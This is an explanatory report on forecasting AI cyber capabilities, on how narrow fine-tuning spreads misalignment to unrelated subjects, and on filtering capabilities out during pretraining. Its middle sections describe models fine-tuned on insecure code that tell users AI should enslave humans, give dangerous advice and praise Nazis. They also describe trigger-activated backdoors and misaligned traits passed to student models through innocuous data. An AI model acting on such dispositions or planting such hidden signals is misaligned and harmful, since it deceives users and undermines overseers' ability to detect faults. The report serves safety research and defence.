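The improvement in the first column is gradual, but someone who tests only the complete 100-step task will see the model fail almost every time until its accuracy per step passes about 0.95. Developers can see the improvement much earlier by measuring the individual steps, which is the most useful practical lesson from the dispute.

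The jump matters even when the arithmetic explains it, because an attacker gets nothing from an exploit that is nine-tenths correct. The arithmetic also doesn't explain every jump. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer. They still found sudden improvement on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on CommonsenseQA. Both are multiple-choice tests, so the score doesn't depend on producing a long chain of correct steps. The formula also doesn't explain why accuracy per step rises, and it assumes that a model is as accurate on the hundredth step as on the first.

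### Fine-tuning early models and tracking precursors

If every current model fails at a task, their scores give no trend for predicting when later models will succeed. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning weak models on a task made the jump in scores come earlier, and that more fine-tuning data brought it earlier still. They used that pattern to estimate when the jump would come without fine-tuning.

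They began with checkpoints from a family of open models and fine-tuned copies of each on different amounts of task data, often only a few hundred examples for the smallest sets. They then fitted

$$\text{score} = A\,\max(E(D)-L,\,0)+B, \qquad E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C.$$

Here $L$ is the model's pretraining loss and $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples. The score stays at a floor of $B$ until the loss falls below $E(D)$, and then rises with slope $A$. The second formula, with fitted constants $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$, describes how this threshold changes with $D$. To forecast ordinary use, Snell and colleagues set $D$ to the few examples a user might put in a prompt.

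On four standard benchmarks, the researchers located the threshold to within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms). In some cases the forecast worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation as those used to make it. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gives that fourfold range, which provides little warning to a developer who plans to use ten times as much computation for the next model. The researchers also tested the method only on benchmarks where larger models had already succeeded, so they could check the forecasts.

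The coding company would do this by fine-tuning its current checkpoints on exploit tasks and recording how many examples each needs before it starts to succeed. If that number falls quickly from one checkpoint to the next, the capability will probably emerge soon. The company would have to run these tests in a secure environment, because a successful test produces a model that can write exploits.

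A precursor can also give warning during a single training run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied how small networks learn to continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. The networks first develop a precursor to this ability, an internal component that reads information from the previous token. Howe trained 30 networks on an artificial language, differing only in random seed. The precursor appeared a median of 975 steps before the copying ability, or about 15% of the training run. Networks that developed the precursor earlier also learned to copy earlier, in almost exactly the same order (a correlation of 0.977).

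A rule based on training loss matched the order equally well, but it gave only 50 steps' warning. Howe also fixed a forecasting rule in advance and tested it on ten networks with a new configuration and ten trained on a new language. The actual time fell within the predicted interval for all ten networks with the new configuration and for nine of the ten trained on the new language.

Howe then designed a language in which looking back at the previous token was useful for another reason. Ten networks that could not learn to copy still developed the precursor, so the rule gave ten false alarms. Requiring early signs of the copying behaviour as well as the precursor removed all ten. In separate experiments, a monitor that Howe had tuned to avoid false alarms under one training recipe no longer gave advance warning when the recipe changed.

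These networks were very small, and researchers already understood the capability well. To do the same for exploit writing, a developer would first have to find out which internal components it depends on. Behavioural precursors are more practical for now, such as how reliably an assistant produces inputs that crash a program and explains why they do.

### What carries over to new conditions

The forecasts so far cover models that get larger or train for longer. Models can also apply a skill to conditions missing from their training data, and controlled experiments show that this transfer can succeed in one respect and fail in another.

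Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, trained small language models from scratch to find shortest routes on grid maps. Pretraining used random walks on all the maps, so the models could learn which places were adjacent. Fine-tuning then used shortest routes from a single map. The models found shortest routes on the other maps more than 90% of the time. But when the routes were longer than any in the fine-tuning data, the success rate fell sharply, even on the map used for fine-tuning.

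Perhaps the models simply had more chances to make a mistake on a longer route. To test this, Tong and colleagues split each long route into two parts of familiar length and asked the models for each part separately.

| Length of the whole route | Both parts correct | Whole route correct | Whole route correct when both parts were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 30 steps | 85% | 77% | 81% |
| 31 to 40 steps | 80% | 53% | 59% |

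If compounding errors explained every failure, the models would have got about 80% of the longest routes right, but they got only 53%. They could usually solve both parts but often failed to carry the same procedure through from start to finish. The formula $p^n$ would have overestimated these models' success, though it can underestimate the success of an agent that tests its work and tries again, because it recovers from some of its mistakes.

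The limit on length was also easy to remove. Adding slightly longer examples, about 1% of the training data, raised success on 30-step routes to nearly 90%. Adding many more short routes hardly helped. A developer who finds that a model can't complete long attacks shouldn't assume that the limit will remain after a little more training.

Tong and colleagues had the models give the route directly, without writing out any working first. In *How language models extrapolate outside the training data* (2024), models that wrote out a map of the problem before answering succeeded more than 40% of the time at a complexity of 25, after training on problems with a complexity of at most 15. Tests of direct answers may therefore underestimate how far a skill extends when a model writes out its intermediate work.

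The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed as well. Tong and colleagues found that it made training more stable but never beat the best model trained on example answers. By contrast, *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) describes an image-and-text model that got better at navigating real maps after reinforcement learning on artificial mazes. Some of the improvement extended to routes longer than those in its training. The difference may come from the starting models, since reinforcement learning has more to bring out in a model that has already learned a great deal.

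Variety in the training questions improves transfer more than extra solutions to the same questions. With the same number of examples, Tong and colleagues' models reached 94% on new maps when every example was a different question, but 82% when they saw fewer questions with 32 solutions each. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on mathematics problems. In one category, accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.82 when the problems covered as many combinations of operations as possible, but only to 0.72 when the model saw more solutions to fewer problems. A forecaster should therefore check how many of a task's components appear in the training data, even if the complete task never does.

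How a model receives information also affects what it can do with it. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared putting a set of facts in the prompt with fine-tuning on the same facts. One set described invented celebrities. After fine-tuning on sentences that gave a name followed by a description, the model almost never picked the right name when it saw the description first. When all the sentences were in its prompt instead, it almost always picked the right name.

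The gap was smaller when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. Questions about a category for which the model had seen only one fact remained hard either way. Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by having a model work out reversals and other consequences of the facts and adding these to the training data. In many cases this gave better results than putting the facts in the prompt. So a fine-tuned model that can't use a piece of knowledge might still be able to use it when the same material is in the prompt. The coding company should test its assistant with technical documents in the prompt, since users can easily supply them.

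It is harder to tell whether training in mathematical reasoning improves other kinds of reasoning. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, correlate strongly with scores on competition mathematics. The correlation could arise because mathematics training helps with coding, or because the leading developers trained their models heavily on both. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train copies of one model with and without mathematics training and compare how well they code.

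### The jump in Claude Mythos Preview

The causes are also uncertain in the case of Claude Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic restricted because of its skill at developing exploits. In an earlier test, Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic concluded that the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. About a month later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the new model had produced working exploits 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times.

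The blogger harshitrathod (2026) reports 250 attempts, which would make the 181 successes a rate of 72%. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier attempts were less controlled. The 250 attempts also started from 50 groups of crashes, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws, so the successes were not independent. The test used only one part of the browser, without the other defences that normally surround it.

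A second test supports the same conclusion, though. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst failure they can cause on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control over what the program does next, on ten separate targets.

Some of the jump arises because the success rates of individual steps multiply over a multi-step task. Suppose an exploit needed ten equally difficult steps and Opus 4.6 had made 300 attempts. Two successes would mean about 61% accuracy per step, and a 72% success rate would mean 97%. Cutting the failure rate per step from 39% to 3% between two models would still be a very large improvement.

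Anthropic says it "did not explicitly train" the model to develop exploits and that the skill was a by-product of general improvements (Carlini et al.). If this is right, forecasts of exploit skill should closely follow general coding ability.

Beren Millidge (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects instead that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks with reinforcement learning. Attacks suit this method because a program can easily check whether they worked and there is plenty of software to practise on. Millidge also cites the model's huge gains in cybersecurity, substantial gains in software engineering and smaller gains in most other areas. In his view, a sharp rise in one capability usually comes from training aimed at it, whereas a larger pretraining run brings broad but modest gains.

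Millidge calls this highly speculative and says he has no inside information. It also contradicts a direct statement by the people who built the model. The uneven gains are only weak evidence against that statement, since multi-step tasks can turn a general improvement into a large jump in one score. However, "did not explicitly train" might allow for a lot of practice at related tasks, such as finding and repairing flaws. Anthropic could settle much of the question by publishing which kinds of tasks it used in reinforcement learning.

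Others doubted there was much of a jump to explain. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that the model fits the existing trend given its larger size and the time that had passed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

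Epoch AI found the gain in discovering flaws much less clear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations rose after the launch, reaching 262% above the 2025 average in May, but those organisations were also spending far more on looking for them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. Epoch AI's review is good evidence that the jump in exploit development was real, but it measures the size of the jump, so it doesn't help decide between Anthropic's explanation and Millidge's.

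What a forecaster should watch depends on which explanation is right. If exploit skill comes with general coding ability, the coding company should expect it to rise with every better version of the assistant. If it comes from targeted practice, the company can avoid some of it by choosing training tasks carefully, but competitors could reproduce the skill in smaller models. Millidge expected open-weight models to reach a similar level within a year. Until the cause is clearer, it is safer to plan for both.

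### A forecasting routine

The company could combine these methods as follows.

1. Write down the task, the testing set-up and the score that would change its plans, for example a working exploit in one attempt out of a hundred.
2. Break the task into steps, and measure each step as well as the whole. Give the model technical documents, tools and repeated attempts if real users would have them.
3. Fit a trend to older models and use it to predict the newest one. The error in that prediction is the minimum uncertainty to attach to the next forecast.
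4. Predict the exploit score from the model's general scores and compare the prediction with the measured result.
5. Fine-tune successive checkpoints on the task in a secure environment, and record how many examples each one needs.
6. Before training starts, write down a range for the new model's score and a list of the planned changes in data and training tasks. Repeat the tests during training and on every later version.

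The clearest sign of trouble with a forecast is a new model that falls outside the predicted range, especially if the next one misses in the same direction. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of the longest cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by the time a human expert needs. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both substantially exceeded even that faster trend. A forecaster in this position should widen the range and stop treating each miss as an exception.

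A test also stops being useful when models get nearly everything right. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, even under a tight limit on how much text it could process, so those tasks couldn't measure the limit of its ability. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that models max out tests within months, though the designers meant them to last for years. The company needs harder tasks ready before models max out its current ones, or its measured trend will flatten while the capability keeps growing.

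Changes in the training recipe are another reason to distrust an old forecast, as Howe's monitors showed. The company should make a new forecast whenever it adds a type of reinforcement learning task, even if the model stays the same size. It also shouldn't wait for a new model name. When AISI tested a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, it completed a simulated network attack that no model had completed before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

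## How narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning can change a model's dispositions as well as its capabilities, and the change sometimes extends to subjects absent from the fine-tuning data. A coding assistant fine-tuned on a few thousand new examples may start answering questions about health or money differently, and coding tests would not show this. Researchers have produced such changes by fine-tuning models on faulty code, old bird names and lists of numbers.

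### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), in which Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for help and the assistant replied with code that contained a security flaw, without comment or warning. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks, as the researchers expected. But it also told users that AI should enslave humans, gave them dangerous or illegal advice and praised Nazi ideology, all in reply to harmless questions unrelated to code.

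To measure the effect, the researchers asked eight open-ended questions many times each, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100 and filtered out incoherent answers. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original 0% of the time. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

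These rates depend heavily on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the researchers had picked the eight questions because they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code models with three controls.

| Fine-tuning data | Possible explanation under test | Similar broad misalignment? |
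|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Any fine-tuning on code has this effect | No |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | The model has only lost its refusals | No |
| The same insecure code, but the user openly asks for it, for instance for teaching | The flawed code is enough by itself | No |

The control in which the user openly requests flaws is the most informative, because the code is identical. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's apparent intent during fine-tuning matters, not just the content of its answers. Hiding flaws in code deceives the user, whereas writing a flawed program requested for a lesson does not. The coding company might use this finding when training a special version on exploits for a vetted security team, since examples in which the user asks for an exploit are probably less risky than examples in which the assistant secretly adds one without being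 asked. Inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, relies on a similar idea.

Emergent misalignment is also easy to miss. The insecure-code models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, so a test of refusals could make them look safe. Misaligned answers became more common when the researchers asked for replies formatted as Python code, even in models that had seemed unaffected when asked the ordinary questions. The researchers also trained a model to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's message.

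Many datasets besides insecure code have this effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write incorrect answers in eight fields, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. Fine-tuning on any one of these sets caused broad misalignment, and subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than absurd ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also caused broad misalignment, although a reward carries far less information than a written example.

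Language models generated most of these datasets. When Wang and colleagues used incorrect answers written by people, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) did find broad misalignment with human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted answers also caused some. Fine-tuning itself may therefore cause part of the damage, whatever the quality of the data.

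### Harmless examples with broad effects

A dataset can have broad effects even if it contains nothing harmful. Researchers call this weird generalisation. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with 208 now-obsolete American bird names from an 1838 book. Each training example asked for a kind of bird and gave one of these names. After fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4.1 talked like someone from the 19th century on many other subjects. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models.

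Clarke and colleagues found that the other examples in the training set can strengthen the effect. They put the same user name in every prompt with old bird names. An open-weight model trained on these examples alone gave 19th-century answers to prompts with that name only 8.1% of the time. When they added many examples with modern bird names and different user names, the rate rose to 71.9% but stayed low for prompts with other names.

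Their explanation is that training on the old names alone doesn't tie the style to the user name, because the style could equally belong to the task of naming birds. The modern examples provide the missing contrast. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data on its own may therefore see almost no effect, then see a strong one after mixing the batch with clean data.

A filter for harmful content would not remove old bird names. A person reading the dataset could notice that the names are old, but some datasets contain nothing unusual that a reader could notice.

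### Subliminal learning

In distillation, a student model imitates the outputs of a teacher. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that the student can pick up the teacher's dispositions from outputs that seem unrelated to those dispositions. They call this subliminal learning.

Researchers told a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that was not a properly formatted list, kept 10,000 of the rest, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on them. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards. Lists from a model that had not been told it loved owls caused no such shift.

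Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, had it generate lists of numbers, and removed any list containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with below 1% for students of aligned teachers. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only those that were correct and that another model judged harmless. A student trained on these solutions still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

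The effect depends on the student and teacher starting from the same model or a very similar one. The preference for an animal did not reliably carry over between different models, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share the same starting weights. If the lists contained some coded reference to owls, other models should have been able to learn from it too. Putting the lists in a prompt instead of fine-tuning on them also had no effect.

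Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. The core of the argument is short if the student learns by reducing squared error. Suppose both models start with weights $\theta_0$, and one small training step moves the teacher to $\theta_0+\delta$. For any input, let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs change with the weights. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce that difference, its weights change by

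$$\Delta = \eta J^{\top}J\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore moves in the same general direction as the teacher, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the input was. Since the teacher's step improved its performance on its own training task, the student's step will normally make the student better at that task too. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem covers only one small step, so it explains why a trait can pass between models but not how strongly it will.

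This affects any developer who uses an existing model to write training data for its successor, a common practice. The coding company could check every generated solution for errors and still pass on a fault in the model that wrote them. Generating the data with an unrelated model would be safer, although that model's visible mistakes would still carry over.

### Why the behaviour spreads

A theorem helps explain subliminal learning, but researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many components, each with a direction in the space of possible activations. They picked out components that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data, then tested them by steering, which means adding a multiple of a component's direction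 to the activations while the model answers.

The most influential component, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the training loss by making bad advice about cars more likely, but it also makes the character's other behaviour more likely.

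The loss of safety training during fine-tuning can't fully explain emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared this explanation with the persona explanation in Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model. They trained four versions, using either secure or insecure code and either an adapter or changes to all the weights. All four moved back towards the model's state before its assistant training by about the same amount. Only the version trained on insecure code with an adapter moved towards the persona direction, and only that version became noticeably misaligned. Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a model that had no safety training.

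The persona direction is also only a partial explanation. When Drake and Eberstadt removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the misalignment rate fell from 21% to 10%. Adding the direction to a related model had a small effect, producing misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Steering the model away from the persona during training on the medical advice increased its later misalignment from about 24% to 50%, perhaps because training compensated by pushing the weights further towards the persona.

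*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a change might spread to unrelated subjects. It studied a 12-billion-parameter model that had learned, for example, to prefer risky options and could then describe itself as risk-seeking. The adapter trained during fine-tuning shifted the network's activity in nearly the same direction on a training example as on an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Training a single fixed vector in place of the adapter worked as well or better on most of the tasks tested. Because the network adds this vector whatever the subject, it affects more than the training task.

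Wang, Engels and colleagues did not test emergent misalignment, but other researchers have produced it with the smallest possible adapter, which can only add a multiple of one direction at each place it acts. An added vector is compatible with the persona explanation, since it could point towards a persona, but it doesn't imply that the model will behave the same way everywhere. In one experiment, a fixed vector made the model take risks only when a trigger was present, because the rest of the network responded to the vector differently in different contexts.

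Turner, Soligo and colleagues argue that training finds a general solution rather than a narrow one, such as giving bad advice only about medicine, because the general solution is easier to learn. Zhang and colleagues summarise this result as showing that the general solution is more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. The broader rule was also the simpler one in the billing example. Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate (the size of each training step) changed over time, but no run gave meaningfully better behaviour elsewhere while fitting the training data equally well.

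Drake and Eberstadt's results suggest that whether the narrow or the broad solution is easier to learn depends on the training method. On insecure code, training an adapter produced misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% when all the weights were changed. Among adapters, the smallest had the highest rate (10.4%) and the largest the lowest (1.3%). They think a small adapter has too little capacity to learn the narrow skill separately, so it strengthens an existing persona. However, changing all the weights did cause broad misalignment, at a rate of about 22%, when the data were openly bad medical advice. The adapter effect also disappeared in two smaller models from the same family.

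The explanations fit together fairly well. Pretraining leaves a model with directions that affect many kinds of behaviour, and strengthening one of them is often the easiest way to fit narrow data. The evidence that a single direction accounts for every case is weaker. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that training on different datasets activated different mixtures of components, including several connected with sarcasm, and led to different kinds of bad behaviour.

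### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 unfinished sentences in place of the eight questions. For each model, they compared a version trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. Three others showed it with one random seed but not another. Larger models tended to show larger effects (a correlation of 0.67), and the two open models with consistent effects both had more than 200 billion weights.

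Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found no clear relationship with model size in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, which showed almost no increase in bad behaviour. Their result on size may be compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's, because their largest model had 70 billion weights and Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation depended mainly on models above 200 billion.

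The average shift in behaviour varied widely between models. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible behaviour), it was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B but only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Both figures are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the adapters left an important part of most of its layers unchanged, which may partly explain its small shift.

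Measuring the behaviours separately revealed changes that the original eight questions missed. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on the same scale. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A model can therefore change substantially and still have a low rate on the eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein's count of two models out of 12 might be higher with a different test.

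### Stopping early and repairing the model afterwards

If misalignment appears only after a model has learned the task, a developer can save checkpoints during fine-tuning and use one from before the misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this by looking for the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code model was not significantly worse than the secure-code model, then did the same for reckless medical advice.

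| | Insecure code | Reckless medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended with broad misalignment | 28% | 100% |
| Average share of the task learned before it appeared | 93% | 38.6% |
| Affected runs that could avoid it and keep at least 90% of the task skill | 5 of 7 | None |

Early stopping worked well for code, but it required frequent checks because DeepSeek-V3.1's training had to stop at step 8 of 40. Developers who can't save checkpoints, as with GPT-4o, can lower the learning rate instead. Cutting it to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of GPT-4o's misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task skill.

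The medical results are much less encouraging. Schreiber and Goldstein think this is because bad medical advice is close in meaning to their test sentences about harm and safety, whereas insecure code is not. Even for code, a checkpoint that shows no significant difference may still differ slightly. Under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version.

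Betley and colleagues are more sceptical of early stopping. In a different Qwen model, they also saw coding behaviour change before broader behaviour did, but the skill being trained kept improving while misalignment rose. Whether stopping early is acceptable therefore depends partly on how much of that later improvement the developer needs.

Repairing a misaligned model may take fairly little data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment rate to 0.1%. Using good health advice instead of secure code worked nearly as well. However, the model trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so fine-tuning can remove broad misalignment without removing the narrow behaviour that led to it.

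In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a 14-billion-weight model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to repair it, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared. They studied only one model, but a developer who relies on a quick repair should check that the good and bad examples don't differ in some superficial way.

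### Predicting how far a change will spread

A fine-tuner would ideally know the extent of the change before release, or even before training. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a fairly regular relationship between behaviour inside and outside the training subject. They trained five open models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject and measured the same behaviour on others. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate on the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate on another subject, then approximately

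$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into the matching point on a standard bell curve. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the pair of subjects but were similar across most models. To see what the formula implies, suppose $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\beta=0.5$. A model that gives unsafe answers to 90% of medical questions would then do so for about 56% of questions on the other subject. If its medical rate were 50%, the other rate would be about 31%.

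Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along this line. On advice data, stopping early therefore reduces the spread mainly by reducing how much the model learns, which fits Schreiber and Goldstein's medical results. Training only the last few layers of the network lowered $\beta$ for unsafe answers but made no difference for flattery, which spread to other subjects almost completely.

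The formula works less well for a model the researchers left out when fitting it. For such a model, it typically explained 67% of the variation in the rate of unsafe answers on other subjects, compared with 94% for flattery. A developer could fit the formula to earlier fine-tuned models to get a first estimate for a new one, but would still need to test the new model.

Before fine-tuning a model, Zhang and colleagues recorded its internal activations as it read each test question, then used them to predict how harmful its answer would be after fine-tuning. The predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in harmfulness across questions. That is enough to help choose which questions to test first, but much of the result still depends on the training data and other factors.

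Internal measurements can also warn of misalignment during development, before tests detect it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. Their tests showed misalignment when 25% of health examples or 75% of code examples were bad. The toxic-persona component became noticeably more active at only 5%, when the tests showed no misalignment. A developer could monitor this component if earlier work had identified it in the model.

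How widely a trained behaviour spreads also depends on the prompt used in training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers trained a model to behave under a special prompt much as it does under its default one. Behaviours they then taught it under the special prompt spread more widely in all nine conditions tested. Behaviours learned in a role far from the model's usual one may spread less.

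Distance in meaning from the training data is another rough guide to how far a change will spread. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at ICML in 2026, describes models trained on conversations in which people stated liberal or conservative beliefs. The resulting political shift weakened as questions moved further from politics, but it still affected a separate task measuring gender bias. Training on documents that presented claims as facts, such as claims about factory farming, changed the models' attitudes only on closely related questions.

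The coding company should therefore test each fine-tuned version on security advice, general advice and subjects far from software, and compare it with a control trained on the same prompts with good answers. Some of the test questions should use the format of the training data. The forecasting routine also fine-tunes checkpoints on exploit tasks, so the company should treat those copies as possibly misaligned and avoid using them to write training data for the product.

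## Keeping a capability out during pretraining

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has most of its knowledge, and a capability learned in pretraining is hard to remove. If the coding company wants to keep exploit development out of the weights, it should act during pretraining. The two main methods are data filtering, which removes the relevant text before the model sees it, and gradient routing, which keeps the text but directs what the model learns from it into a part of the network that the developer can later remove.

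### How data filtering works

The basic procedure is the same for any subject:

1. Define the unwanted subject and label a sample of text according to that definition.
2. Train a small classifier on the sample, then use it to estimate how likely each document or token in the training data is to belong to the subject.
3. Choose a threshold and remove everything that scores above it.
4. Pretrain the model on what is left.
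5. Pretrain a twin on the unfiltered data, and compare the two on the unwanted subject, on neighbouring subjects and on everything else.

Setting a low threshold for the filter removes more of the unwanted text but also more harmless text. Comparing the filtered model with one trained the same way on unfiltered data is necessary because a low score on the unwanted subject might only mean that the model is small or poorly trained.

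Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used this procedure to keep medical knowledge out of language models while preserving knowledge of biology. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous abilities because they could not afford to train models large enough to show those. Their definition of medicine included symptoms, treatments, virology and neurology, but not psychiatry, public health or childcare.

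The labels for single tokens came from a sparse autoencoder for an existing model, Gemma 2 9B. Another language model used descriptions of the autoencoder's components to pick out the medical ones, and about 600 of these passed a quality check. A token counted as medical if at least two of these components were unusually active on it. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the components, so it covered the whole phrase "insert the catheter", not only the last word.

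Running the autoencoder over all the training data would have taken too much compute. Rathi and Radford therefore used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a classifier on top of a much smaller network, with 224 million weights. This network reads text in both directions, since only the context shows whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program.

### Why removing tokens costs less than removing documents

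Text about other subjects often contains medical passages. In Rathi and Radford's data, about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token. One document about hydroponic farming mentioned E. coli and salmonella in passing. A document filter has to discard the whole document or let the medical passage through, whereas a token filter can remove the passage and keep the rest.

Filtering out whole documents also removes a lot of non-medical text. The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical according to the token labels. To compare document filtering with token filtering, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million weights at thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology than those trained with document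 filtering.

A developer can filter a token in two ways. With masking, the model reads the token as context but doesn't train to predict it. With removal, a placeholder replaces the token, so the model never sees the original. Masking keeps the surrounding sentences coherent, but it was less effective than removal, and the model may still learn something about medical words from reading them.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

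Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and expressed the effect of filtering as a slowdown in learning. Let $C_f$ be the computation used to train the filtered model, and $C_b$ the computation with which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss on medical text. Then

$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C_f}{C_b}.$$

For the largest model, token removal caused a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, meaning that the model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30 times.

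When developers balance the size of a model against the amount of training data, computation grows roughly with the square of the number of weights, so a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller. On medical text, the filtered model with 1.8 billion weights was about as good as an unfiltered one with 22 million. With document filtering, it would match an unfiltered model with about 330 million.

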